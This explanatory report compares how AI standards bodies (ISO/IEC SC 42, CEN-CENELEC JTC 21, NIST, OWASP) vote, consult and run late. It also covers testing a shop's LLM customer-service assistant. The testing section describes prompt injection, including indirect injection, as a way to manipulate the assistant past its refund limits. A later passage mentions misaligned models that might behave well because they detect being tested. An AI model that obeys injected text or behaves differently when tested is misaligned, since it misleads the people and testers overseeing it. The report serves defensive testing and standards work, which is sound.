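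A committee that cannot pass a standard can publish a weaker document instead. A Technical Specification may contain requirements, but it needs approval from only two-thirds of the participating members who vote, and the one-quarter rule does not apply. The 21 to 9 vote that did not pass the standard would be enough to pass a Technical Specification. SC 42 has published one, ISO/IEC TS 4213, on measuring how well machine learning systems classify things, a subject close to the melanoma company's problem. A Technical Report needs only a simple majority, but it may not contain requirements or recommendations. The letters "TS" or "TR" before a document's number show how much agreement it needed.

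### What happens to an objection

ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. They add that it need not be unanimous. This sounds much like the IETF's rough consensus, but it depends more on who objects. Under the Directives, an objection counts as sustained opposition only if:

- someone raised it at a meeting with minutes;
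- an important part of the interests concerned maintains it; and
- it is incompatible with what the committee has agreed.

The committee's leaders decide whose interests are important enough for their opposition to count. If they find sustained opposition, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they may go ahead if they fail. The Directives state that sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto".

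An engineer who alone spots a serious flaw is probably better off at the IETF, which must answer even one person's objection. At SC 42, the engineer needs allies, or at least a national body willing to submit the point as a comment, which the committee must then answer. A whole industry or a group of countries is in a stronger position at SC 42, because its size is a reason to take the objection seriously.

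Only national bodies can appeal, and they have eight weeks to do so. An appeal against SC 42 goes first to its parent JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology. It can then go to the boards that manage technical work and finally to the governing councils. A national body can appeal because a committee broke the rules or made a decision that would harm trade, safety, health or the environment. An appeal about a draft must also raise a question of principle or show that the text could damage the reputation of ISO or IEC. An appeal can delay publication, but work continues through the final ballot in the meantime.

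Appeals are hard to win. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the approval of ISO/IEC 29500 in 2008, and ISO and IEC rejected all four appeals.

### CEN-CENELEC: a request from Brussels

A harmonised standard for the AI Act starts with a request from the European Commission rather than from a country. The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC a first request in 2023, before the Act was law, and replaced it in 2025. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations and can refuse a request. Their technical boards, on which each country has a delegate, vote on whether to accept it.

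JTC 21 then does the work under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026). At least five countries must commit to take part in a new project. Once the project begins, a "standstill" bars all national bodies from publishing a national standard that would interfere with the European one. For example, if DIN disliked the direction of the European draft, it could not publish its own German standard on the same subject.

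Drafting works much as it does in SC 42, and each country has a single delegation on the committee. The convenor of a working group does not have to come from a country with a vote. For example, Small Business Standards is an association that represents small firms and cannot vote. The European Commission told the Ombudsman's inquiry into AI standards that the association leads the group writing the standards on risk management and quality management.

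The experts have to choose their verbs carefully. Bisconti and Galisai explain that "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. If the melanoma company "should" report its rate of missed cancers separately, it can leave the figure out and still comply with the standard. An annex maps the requirements to specific provisions of the law, so that a company knows which legal duties the standard covers.

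The chair of JTC 21 first tries to get every country to agree on a draft, and settles for consensus if that is impossible. If consensus is still in doubt, a majority of the countries can send the draft to the next stage, and the committee records the opposition.

The national bodies then put the draft out for public comment for twelve weeks, or sixteen if one of them asks in time. During this enquiry, a patients' group in Spain could complain to the Spanish standards body that the draft treats a missed cancer the same as a false alarm. The countries also vote on the draft. JTC 21 must decide what to do about each comment, although it can ask a working group to do most of the analysis.

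If the vote is positive and JTC 21 accepts no technical changes, it can publish the standard without another vote. Otherwise the revised text goes to a formal vote, or to a second public enquiry if the committee wants one. A third enquiry is not possible. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC relaxed these steps for some AI standards because the work was behind schedule.

The formal vote lasts eight weeks, and a country that votes no must explain why. After a positive vote, only the technical boards can approve a technical change, and only in exceptional cases. In the last step, ratification, the technical board just notes that the standard has passed and sets the dates by which countries must adopt it.

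National bodies can choose whether to adopt an ISO standard, but they must normally publish a European standard unchanged as a national one, usually within six months, and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. This generally applies even if their country voted against the standard.

### Counting people as well as countries

In an ISO ballot, Malta's vote counts as much as Germany's. European standards need a weighted vote, and CEN and CENELEC weight it differently.

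In CEN, at least 55% of the members voting must be in favour, and their countries must have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. CENELEC requires a simple majority of members and 71% of weighted votes. The weights are fixed and range from 3 for Malta and Iceland to 29 for the largest countries. Neither body counts abstentions.

If the Commission has requested the standard, CEN and CENELEC count the votes twice. One count includes all 34 members. The other includes only the 29 from the European Economic Area (EEA), which are the EU countries, Norway and Iceland, and leaves out Britain, Türkiye, Switzerland, Serbia and North Macedonia. If the two results differ, the EEA count decides. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy*, the organisations adapted their rules to comply with a 2022 EU regulation.

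Suppose Germany, France and Austria vote against a requested standard, and the other 31 members vote for it. The results under CEN's rules, using its 2026 population figures, would be:

| Count | Members in favour | Population in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 members | 91% | 74.3% | Passes |
| 29 EEA members | 90% | 64.7% | Fails |

The standard would remain undecided while JTC 21 discussed it and advised the technical boards, which would look for a compromise. If they found none, the EEA members would decide by another weighted vote. Austria's vote is decisive here because Germany and France alone have only 33.3% of the EEA's population, which is too little to block a text.

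The opposite case is simpler. If Germany, Britain and Türkiye voted no and everyone else voted yes, the text would fail among all members, with 62% of the population in favour, but pass among EEA members, with 82%. CEN would then adopt it, and Germany would have to implement it, but Britain and Türkiye would not.

In a close ballot, the choice between CEN's and CENELEC's voting rules can also decide whether a standard passes. Germany, France and Austria have 68 of the 333 weighted votes in the EEA under CENELEC's system, so if only they voted against, almost 80% would be in favour and the standard would pass both counts. Either CEN or CENELEC leads each JTC 21 project, and the leader's voting rules apply. The lead normally depends on where the committee has its secretariat, but JTC 21 can change it by simple majority if the project's content suits the other organisation better.

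### One text, two ballots

Before writing its own standard, a European committee must check whether there is international work it could use. CEN has cooperated with ISO under the Vienna Agreement since 1991, and CENELEC cooperates with the IEC under the Frankfurt Agreement of 2016, which replaced earlier agreements.

CEN and CENELEC can adopt international standards in two main ways. They can take a published standard, with changes for Europe if necessary, as they did in 2023 with ISO/IEC 22989, SC 42's standard on AI concepts and terminology. They can also offer a new project to the international organisation, which drafts the text while both sides hold ballots on it in parallel. Each side counts votes by its own rules. Opposition from Germany, France and Austria alone would have little effect on an ISO ballot with 34 countries voting, since they would cast only 9% of the votes, but it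 could still block the same text in Europe.

Bisconti and Galisai recommend that European standards reuse international clauses where possible, because this reduces conflicting requirements for companies that sell worldwide. But they point out that some duties in EU law have no international counterpart, so Europe has to write its own text for them, as it did with EN 18286 on quality management.

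### Observers with influence

Commission officials attend JTC 21's plenary and working group meetings as observers. They explain what the law requires and comment on drafts, but they do not write them and cannot vote. Seven officials had registered as observers when the Commission replied to the Ombudsman, and five of them worked in the AI Office unit that supervises the AI Act's implementation. According to CEN (2025), the Commission has permanent access to CEN's drafts, so its officials can read a text before the public enquiry.

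In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards for the Act. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the structure and scope of the standards, and how the standards fitted together. JTC 21 could fix these problems before the Commission assessed the finished texts.

The Commission maintains that it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements. That is the formal rule, but legal comments are hard to separate from technical ones in a meeting. If an official says that a robustness test is too vague to satisfy the Act, that is a legal opinion, but the experts can only act on it by changing the test. They are free to ignore the official, but they know that the Commission will later decide whether their standard gives companies a presumption of conformity, which is the main reason many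 companies want it. This probably gives the Commission, a non-voting observer, more influence than most of the voting countries.

### NIST: comments without a ballot

NIST's AI guidance is voluntary, so US law does not require the formal consultation that an agency must hold before it issues binding rules. NIST consults widely anyway. For the AI Risk Management Framework, Congress also passed a law in January 2021 directing NIST to develop it with public and private organisations within two years.

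NIST began work on its AI Risk Management Framework in July 2021 with a request for information, a public notice asking what the framework should cover. It held a workshop in October and published a short concept paper in December. It released a first full draft in March 2022 and a second in August, allowing about six weeks for comments on each. It published the final version on 26 January 2023. NIST says it received about 400 sets of comments on the drafts from more than 240 organisations.

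The March draft sorted the qualities of a trustworthy system into technical characteristics, "socio-technical" characteristics and guiding principles. By August, NIST had replaced this scheme with a single list that includes safety, security and privacy. NIST staff only had to be persuaded that the new version was better, whereas an ISO committee would have needed consensus among its participating members to make such a change.

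NIST handles its newer documents on testing in a similar way. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, published a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. Anyone, including a doctoral student, could comment until 31 March without a national body's sponsorship, which made commenting as open as it is at the IETF. But only NIST staff decide what to do with the comments. NIST has also released "zero drafts", early texts for other standards bodies to develop.

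The main strength of this procedure is that one organisation is responsible for the text, so it can keep the text coherent and does not need to add vague wording to win the last few votes. However, commenters have no vote to make NIST take them seriously, and they cannot appeal to a higher committee if it does not.

### Who can stop a text

CEN defines consensus as ISO and IEC do, but CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* explains that at the last stage it measures consensus by counting its members' votes. ISO and IEC do much the same in their final ballot. Both systems therefore require consensus while experts are writing a text and a large majority when countries approve it. The final vote gives a definite result, but a country with a strong objection can be outvoted without ever getting a satisfactory answer, which Resnick's account of rough consensus would not allow.

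No country can block a text on its own at ISO or CEN-CENELEC. If all 34 CEN members voted under ISO's rules, nine would have to oppose a text to block it. Under CEN's own rules, three can be enough if they include Germany and France. Large European countries can therefore block a European standard much more easily than an international one. The chairs of SC 42 and JTC 21 can also hold back a draft before any ballot by finding that there is no consensus yet. The Commission cannot stop CEN and CENELEC from publishing a standard, but it can deny the standard legal effect under the AI Act.

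NIST doesn't need consensus to approve a document, so only its own leaders and the government they answer to can block one. The government can also reopen a finished document. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the Risk Management Framework. The organisations that had commented on the framework over eighteen months had no vote on the original text or the proposed removals.

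## What the documents ask a tester to do

Suppose an online shop wants to add a customer-service assistant to its website. The assistant runs on a large language model, answers questions about deliveries and returns, and can issue refunds of up to €50. Before launch, a tester has to find out whether a hostile customer could manipulate it into breaking the shop's rules, and how often it gives honest customers wrong answers. OWASP's documents name these failures more precisely, while the ISO/IEC documents explain better how to plan and record the tests. With either set, the shop largely has to decide how many failures are too many, and two competent testers could easily reach opposite verdicts.

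### OWASP: names for the failures

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications calls the first problem "prompt injection", meaning input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. The second problem falls mostly under "misinformation", meaning false or unsupported output that seems credible enough to influence a decision. The third edition, which OWASP (2026) published in August, ranks prompt injection first and misinformation seventh. The shop should also look at "excessive agency", which covers assistants with more tools, permissions or freedom than they need. That entry rose from sixth place to third.

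The ranking is no longer based only on votes. According to Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, practitioners' votes carried about 75% of the weight, and data on 6,639 incidents carried the rest. The votes and the data differ sharply on the shop's two problems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that on incident counts alone, prompt injection would not make the list, while misinformation would be near the top. OWASP's explanation is that security teams "fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That is plausible, but the counts would also be low if injection were less dangerous than practitioners believe.

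The Top 10 is a list of risks and defences, so it has no pass mark. On injection, it advises assuming that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and limiting what the model can do when that happens. A tester can check such limits fairly easily. If ordinary software outside the model enforces the €50 limit, the tester can confirm that from the code, whatever a customer gets the model to say.

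OWASP's AI Testing Guide is closer to a test plan. OWASP's file list for the first version has 32 tests: 14 for the application, seven for the model, six for the infrastructure and five for the data. Four of the application tests fit the shop directly. Two test for prompt injection, one of them for the indirect kind, where hostile text reaches the model through something it reads, such as a customer's uploaded document. The other two test for hallucinations (invented answers) and over-reliance (people trusting the system too much). Another test checks the limits on what an AI agent may do, which would cover refunds.

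A third OWASP document, the *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, is more useful to an auditor. It contains 191 requirements at three levels of assurance. The shop's assistant deals with the public, so the shop should aim for at least level 2. One requirement reads: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." Two auditors with access to the same records would probably agree on whether the shop meets it. A companion wiki lists audit steps, tools, evidence to collect and known gaps for each requirement.

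It is much harder to agree on whether the assistant resists manipulation. An auditor can confirm that a filter exists and that it stopped the inputs they tried, but they cannot try every input. AISVS also leaves out methods for assessing risk, because OWASP believes other frameworks cover them. The shop therefore has to look outside AISVS to decide how much risk is acceptable after the controls are in place.

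Commercial laboratories fill some of these gaps themselves. *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026) is a test plan from SecureIQLab, a private laboratory, based on the 2025 LLM Top 10 and OWASP's older list for web applications. The lists only provide categories, so the laboratory has to devise the test method. Two laboratories could therefore both advertise tests against the OWASP Top 10 and use entirely different inputs. In a student research project at the University of Washington, *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, Jannawar found no unified automated way to turn the Top 10 into repeatable tests that produce evidence.

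### ISO/IEC: a method for planning and recording tests

SC 42's main project on testing is the ISO/IEC 42119 series. In November 2025, SC 42 published Part 2, an overview of testing AI systems, as a Technical Specification that costs 159 Swiss francs. Part 2 is largely a guide to applying an older software testing series, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI. Two documents in that older series count as requirements of Part 2, so a tester who wants to comply also needs them.

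Part 2 starts from risk. The shop's tester would list what could go wrong, such as a refund to someone who never bought anything or a false statement about a customer's right to return goods. They would judge how likely and serious each problem is and choose tests to match. ISO/IEC (2025) includes an example of such a risk assessment, along with test types for data and for models. Part 2 therefore gives the shop a way to derive its own objective, whereas OWASP supplies one.

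The evidence consists of the records that the 29119 series describes, such as a test plan, test cases and a completion report, so that someone who wasn't present can reconstruct what the tester did. In 2014 the International Society for Software Testing started a petition to withdraw the series, arguing that it put paperwork ahead of good testing and that working testers had never reached a consensus on it. The complaint about paperwork has some force here, because a shop could keep perfect records of weak attempts to manipulate its assistant.

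Part 3 covers ways to check a system other than ordinary testing: mathematical proof, simulation, and evaluation, which includes benchmarks. Countries voted on a final draft between July and September 2025, and the draft went back to the committee in October. SC 42 registered a second final draft on 6 February 2026, according to the ISO/IEC (2026) entry in the Serbian standards catalogue.

The 2025 draft has an annex on calibration, which compares a system's confidence with how often it is right. This matters to the shop because a well-calibrated assistant can pass the customer to a human when its confidence is low. The main text of ISO/IEC (2025) defines the calibration measure as the ratio of confidence to accuracy, which is too crude on its own. Suppose the assistant is 90% confident in half its answers but gets 70% of them right, and 70% confident in the other half but gets 90% of them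 right. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 80%, so the ratio is 1 and the assistant wrongly appears perfectly calibrated.

Expected calibration error, one of the measures the draft names, catches the problem. The tester sorts the answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps according to the size of the groups:

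error = (0.5 × |90% − 70%|) + (0.5 × |70% − 90%|) = 20 percentage points

The result depends on how the tester groups the answers. If all the answers were in one group, the error would be zero. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that a standard could require testers to report how they computed calibration, including the groups they used. SC 42's annex is informative, so a tester can ignore it and still follow the rest of the document.

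The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, meaning how well they keep working when their input changes. Part 1, an overview, came out in 2021, and Part 2, on mathematical proof, in 2023. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (2026) shows that Part 3, on statistical methods, was still an enquiry draft in February 2026. Proof works best when the tester can define a small change precisely, such as slightly altering the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Proof is far less practical for the shop, because a customer can reword a request in countless ways and modern language models are very large.

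Two unfinished parts of the 42119 series would suit the shop better. Part 7 covers red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Part 8 covers systems that, like the assistant, take a text prompt and return text. It includes red teaming and the interpretation of results. Singapore proposed Part 8, and SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems* describes its purpose as making results more reproducible and comparable. Part 8 was still a working group's draft in June 2026.

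NIST's draft on automated benchmarks applies mainly to the question about wrong answers. An automated benchmark is a fixed set of questions that a program scores, so the shop could write 1,000 questions about its returns policy and rerun them after every update. A fixed set is less suitable for testing hostile input, because attackers change their approach when one fails.

| Document | Stage reached | Manipulation | Wrong answers |
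|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP LLM Top 10 | Third edition, August 2026 | Prompt injection, ranked first | Misinformation, ranked seventh |
| OWASP AI Testing Guide | First version, November 2025 | Tests for direct and indirect prompt injection | Tests for hallucinations and over-reliance |
| OWASP AISVS | Version 1.0 | Chapters on input validation and adversarial robustness | Chapter on model behaviour and output control |
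| ISO/IEC 42119-2 | Published November 2025 | If the tester's risk assessment includes it | If the tester's risk assessment includes it |
| ISO/IEC 42119-3 | Second final draft, February 2026 | Proofs of robustness | Calibration and benchmarks |
| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | In development, April 2025 | Red teaming | Not its main subject |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Working group's draft, June 2026 | Red teaming | Quality assessment |
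| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Enquiry draft, February 2026 | Statistical robustness | Not its main subject |
| NIST benchmark practices | Draft, January 2026 | Only as a fixed set of prompts | Automated scoring |

### What a clean result proves

If the tester makes 100 attempts to manipulate the assistant and all of them fail, the result is still compatible with such attempts succeeding almost 3% of the time, so the shop can't conclude from it that the assistant is safe.

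If the assistant's real failure rate is *p*, the chance of getting through one attempt without a failure is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through 100 independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^100. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 2.95%

If the real rate were that high, 10,000 similar attempts would produce about 295 failures. Dividing three by the number of trials without a failure gives an approximate bound. The tester needs 299 such trials to bring the bound below 1%, and about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1%. One failure in 100 trials raises the bound to 4.7%.

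This calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble what the assistant will meet in use. Neither is likely with hostile input. A tester learns much less from a hundred rewordings of one idea than from a hundred different ideas, and real attackers look for whatever works and can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. So a tester should state the bound and describe the attempts it covers.

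The statistics are more reliable for ordinary questions, because the shop can randomly sample what its customers ask. If the assistant gets 30 of 1,000 such questions wrong, the estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 4%.

A standard could require these figures. Bisconti and Galisai propose that safety metrics come with confidence intervals and that laboratories report how much their results vary between runs and between types of hardware. They also suggest a statement of which functions the tests covered and which they did not. The documents available to the shop are less demanding:

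- The LLM Top 10 sets no test, so the question of an error margin does not arise.
- An AISVS requirement that begins "Verify that" invites a yes or no. That is fine for a password schedule but says too little about resistance to manipulation.
- A completion report in the 29119 format can record 100 passes without giving an upper bound.
- The draft of ISO/IEC 42119-3 discusses calibration and benchmarking in informative annexes, which place no duty on the tester.
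- NIST can recommend a statement of uncertainty in its benchmark practices but cannot make a company provide one.

The statistical part of the 24029 series was written for neural networks in general, but a customer-service assistant also includes prompts, filters and a refund system, so that part may suit such a requirement less well than it appears to.

### Would two testers agree?

Even a perfectly clear procedure can produce opposite verdicts. Suppose the shop's rule is that the assistant passes if it survives 100 attempts without a failure, and two testers each draw their own 100 attempts at random from the same large collection:

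| Real failure rate | Chance that one tester passes it | Chance that the two testers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 17% |
| 1% | 37% | 46% |
| 3% | 5% | 9% |

If the real failure rate were 1%, the testers would disagree almost half the time, even though neither had made a mistake. A shop that wanted a favourable report could hire several testers and publish the first passing result. More trials would help. It would also help if the shop set a rule before the test, based on a failure rate it can tolerate.

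In practice the testers would also choose different attempts and grade the answers differently. If the shop never accepts returns after 30 days, and the assistant tells a customer that it "usually" doesn't, one tester might mark the answer wrong and another might let it through. IMDA's *Starter Kit*, guidance from Singapore's digital regulator on testing LLM applications, has separate sections on what makes a good test dataset, metric and evaluator. These sections give more practical help with grading than a list of risks can, and since Part 8 builds on the kit, some of this guidance may end up in an international standard.

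A language model's answers also vary from one run to the next. A laboratory can suppress much of this variation by fixing the random seed (the number that starts the model's random choices) and the software versions, but a live service rarely runs under those conditions. Bisconti and Galisai therefore suggest that two tests should count as consistent if the measured property stays stable, even if the wording of the answers differs. Testers would first take a baseline measurement with everything fixed. They would then vary the conditions in a controlled way, for example by rephrasing the prompts, and record how much the result changed. Providers could also supply a ready-made test environment for others to run.

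In other fields, several laboratories test a method by using it to measure the same sample, and the spread of their results shows how far the method can be trusted. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of this kind for the OWASP or ISO/IEC documents, with several independent testers assessing the same assistant. Until someone does, claims that these documents make results comparable rest mostly on how the documents are designed.

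### Whose knowledge is in the text

OWASP's strength is that its contributors know how systems are failing now. OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of AI security experts with the latest Top 10, which includes problems specific to AI, such as weaknesses in the databases that assistants retrieve text from. For the Testing Guide, OWASP lists only two leaders and 24 contributors, and it still gives the project incubator status. That is enough people to write good tests, but probably too few to check all 32 tests on many different systems.

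The formal documents draw on a different profession. SC 42 wrote Part 2 of the 42119 series with SC 7, the international committee for software engineering, and it reflects decades of experience in organising software tests. Part 3 covers several kinds of calibration error and has an annex on benchmarks, and it reflects more knowledge of measurement than anything in the OWASP lists. But its loose definition of calibration reached a final draft, so a formal committee doesn't guarantee good measurement science. The volunteer communities and formal bodies also overlap. For instance, OWASP's AI Exchange claims to have shaped a formal security standard, ISO/IEC 27090.

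Knowledge of harm is the weakest of the three in both sets of documents. The Testing Guide goes well beyond hacking, with tests for biased content, toxic output, and data minimisation and consent. *OWASP AI Testing Guide Explained*, a summary by the training company Practical DevSecOps, lists responsible AI as one of the guide's three aims, alongside security and privacy. But the people who decide what counts as a serious failure are mostly engineers. When security practitioners supply three-quarters of the weight in a ranking, it isn't surprising that prompt injection comes out far ahead of misinformation, an order that customers might well have reversed.

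A lawyer would also weigh the shop's errors differently. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot told customers and ordered it to compensate Jake Moffatt, a passenger the chatbot had misinformed about bereavement discounts. A wrong answer about refund rights is therefore much worse for the shop than one about opening hours, but a plain error rate counts them equally. A consumer group could add that some customers are less able than others to spot or challenge a wrong answer. The risk assessment in Part 2 can cover both points, but only if the shop consults people who know to raise them.

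### Dangerous capabilities and misaligned models

These documents are mainly about the security and quality of applications. Frontier models, the most capable AI systems, also raise the questions of whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon, and whether it might pursue aims that its developer did not intend. None of the Top 10's entries, AISVS's 12 chapters or the Testing Guide's 32 tests is specifically about weapons, although one test is on "capability misuse".

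OWASP comes closer to answering the second question. The Testing Guide has a test for "goal alignment", and the Top 10's entry on excessive agency recommends limits on tools and permissions that would also contain a model with bad aims. This is probably enough for the shop, whose assistant can issue only small refunds and so can do little damage. These measures are much less reassuring for a model with wide access to a company's systems, which might behave well in a test because it detects that it is being tested.

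ISO/IEC (2025) describes the planned red-teaming document as "technology-agnostic", so a laboratory could apply it to a frontier model. But general guidance on running a red team would not specify which capabilities to look for or when to worry. Fort found in 2024 that standards bodies were focusing on AI in general, and suggested frontier topics for standards to cover, including independent scrutiny by outside experts and monitoring for new information about a model's capabilities.

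Anyone can obtain OWASP's and ISO's documents, so neither organisation can safely publish a detailed test of whether a model gives useful help with a weapon. They could publish the rules for the test, such as how many trials to run and how to report uncertainty, while a government laboratory keeps the questions secret. Fort points out that some AI safety institutes, including the British one, already evaluate models and could bring what they learn to the standards committees.

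## How long each route takes, and why

OWASP published the first edition of its LLM Top 10 about three months after starting work. CEN and CENELEC published their first standard for the AI Act more than three years after the European Commission asked for it. But volunteers are not always faster than formal bodies. The IETF usually takes about as long as ISO to publish a standard.

### Elapsed times

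| Document | Start | Finish | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP LLM Top 10, first edition | Project launch, May 2023 | August 2023 | About 3 months |
| OWASP LLM Top 10, second edition | First edition, August 2023 | November 2024 | 15 months |
| OWASP LLM Top 10, third edition | Second edition, November 2024 | August 2026 | 21 months |
| OWASP Top 10 for agentic applications | OWASP's first guide to threats from AI agents, February 2025 | December 2025 | 10 months |
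| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Request for information, July 2021 | January 2023 | 18 months |
| Typical IETF RFC | First Internet-Draft | Publication as an RFC | 38 months (median for 2020) |
| Typical ISO standard | Proposal | Publication | About 36 months (ISO's estimate) |
| EN 18286, quality management | Commission's request, May 2023 | July 2026 | 38 months |
| prEN 18229-1, logging | Commission's request, May 2023 | Forecast for May 2027 | 48 months, if the forecast holds |
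| Other standards requested for the AI Act | Commission's request, May 2023 | Unfinished in December 2026 | 43 months so far |

The starting points are not quite equivalent. OWASP's volunteers were discussing AI agents before they published their first guide, so ten months probably understates how long the agentic list took. NIST's framework took 24 months if counted from the law in which Congress ordered it.

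The IETF median comes from a 2021 study of the organisation's records by Stephen McQuistin and colleagues, who found that the median had risen from about 15 months in 2001. Christian Huitema, a former chair of the Internet Architecture Board, traced a small random sample of RFCs from 2018 and found an average of three years and four months. Drafts spent most of that time, two years and ten months, in working groups rather than in final reviews and editing.

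ISO's figure is an estimate, but it fits the organisation's plans. In a June 2026 list of new projects, ISO (2026) gives some projects 24 months and others, including a method for measuring a pesticide residue in spices, 36 months.

Three years is quick for a European standard. The average is six, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), and in October 2026 the Commission proposed measures to cut it to four. JTC 21 was therefore late mainly relative to its deadlines.

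### Two missed deadlines

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal, and set a deadline of April 2025. The EU published the final law in July 2024, which left nine months to match the standards to it.

By September 2024, 16 of the original 23 months had passed, and CEN and CENELEC were reporting significant delays. JTC 21 had only just adopted the project that became EN 18286, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). The committee had also just decided not to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC, because the European context was too different.

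In April 2025, CEN-CENELEC said that the standards would not be ready until 2026, according to Kroet's *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*. The Commission's revised request, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), nevertheless set a deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline too. JTC 21's secretariat seems to have been working to August 2026, the new deadline given in its slides for national officials in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025).

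### The shortcuts of October 2025

On 30 September 2025, CEN and CENELEC's technical boards postponed all new AI projects that the Commission had not requested, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Two weeks later they agreed on two exceptional measures to make the standards available by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the measures as temporary. The first was to have a small group of experts who were already active in JTC 21 finish six of the most delayed drafts. The second allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a draft without a formal vote if countries voted for it at the enquiry stage.

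Leaders of several of the projects objected within days and asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the consensus process, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). They argued that giving the drafts to handpicked experts broke the organisations' internal rules and the basic principles of standardisation. The law firm CMS also reports in *Speed vs Safety* (2025) that drafters expected the measures to do serious harm. The fast-tracked texts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, where agreement was proving hardest.

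CEN-CENELEC replied that the working groups would still see each draft and comment on it, and that the public enquiry would stay open. National bodies keep a vote under this arrangement, but people who send in comments lose more. Suppose a trade union notices during the enquiry that the bias standard would miss discrimination against part-time workers. JTC 21 could normally correct the text before the formal vote. Under the shortcut, it would publish the text with the flaw and deal with the comment in the next version. If the Commission cited the first version, employers' software suppliers could rely on it in the meantime.

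The shortcuts have not kept the work on schedule. In December 2025, JTC 21 expected to send out a draft on logging, transparency and human oversight on 23 January 2026, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). It did not send out a draft until 28 May, and that draft covered only logging. The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives February 2025 as the original due date for this step. Even EN 18286 seems to have gone through a formal vote, because the logging draft refers to it with the prefix that CEN uses for texts at that stage.

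### The law waits for the standards

The Commission could have written "common specifications", its own fallback technical rules for when standards are missing. *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Commission officials told EU lawmakers in October 2025 that they had neither the time nor the resources. So the Commission was pressing the committee to hurry but did not expect to finish any faster itself.

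In November 2025, it instead proposed changing the law so that the high-risk rules would apply only once standards and other support were in place. The final law sets fixed dates. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It moved the rules for uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products, including the melanoma app, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The regulation's preamble cites both late standards and member states' delays in setting up national authorities as reasons.

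Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. Raposo's main complaint, that the Act demands too much of companies, is a separate question, but the point about time is fair. The new dates leave little room for another delay.

As of the latest available records, EN 18286 is the only standard the Commission has cited for the Act. The risk-management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to national bodies in May 2026. In Germany the public could comment until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). EN 18286 took a little under six months from the end of its enquiry to adoption, and the Commission cited it three months later. At the same pace, CEN and CENELEC would adopt the risk-management standard in May 2027 and the Commission would cite it in August. A company selling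 hiring software would then have four months to apply it before the rules took effect.

The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, three months before the forecast publication date for the logging standard, so the Commission will probably have to extend the request.

The melanoma company is in a worse position. Its most important standard, on accuracy and robustness, was numbered prEN 18229-2 in late 2025. By July 2026 a draft on transparency had that number, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. None of the major drafts it lists is a general standard on accuracy and robustness, and the closest is prEN 18281, on evaluating computer vision systems. Meanwhile, JTC 21 has finished a standard that the Commission did not request, on the skills of professional AI ethicists.

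### Why the work ran late

Some of the delay comes from the novelty of the subject. Adam Leon Smith, who runs a website that tracks the AI Act standards, points out that the Commission asked for standards in areas with no established state of the art. But standards on familiar subjects can also face long delays. Smith gives the example of Europe's main cement standard, whose revision has dragged on for more than a decade.

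JTC 21's size is another cause. Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, describes it as the largest committee anyone in European standardisation has seen. About 200 people registered for its plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. At the time, the risk management group was working through more than 400 requests to reconsider points in its draft, which would take more than eight working days at ten minutes each.

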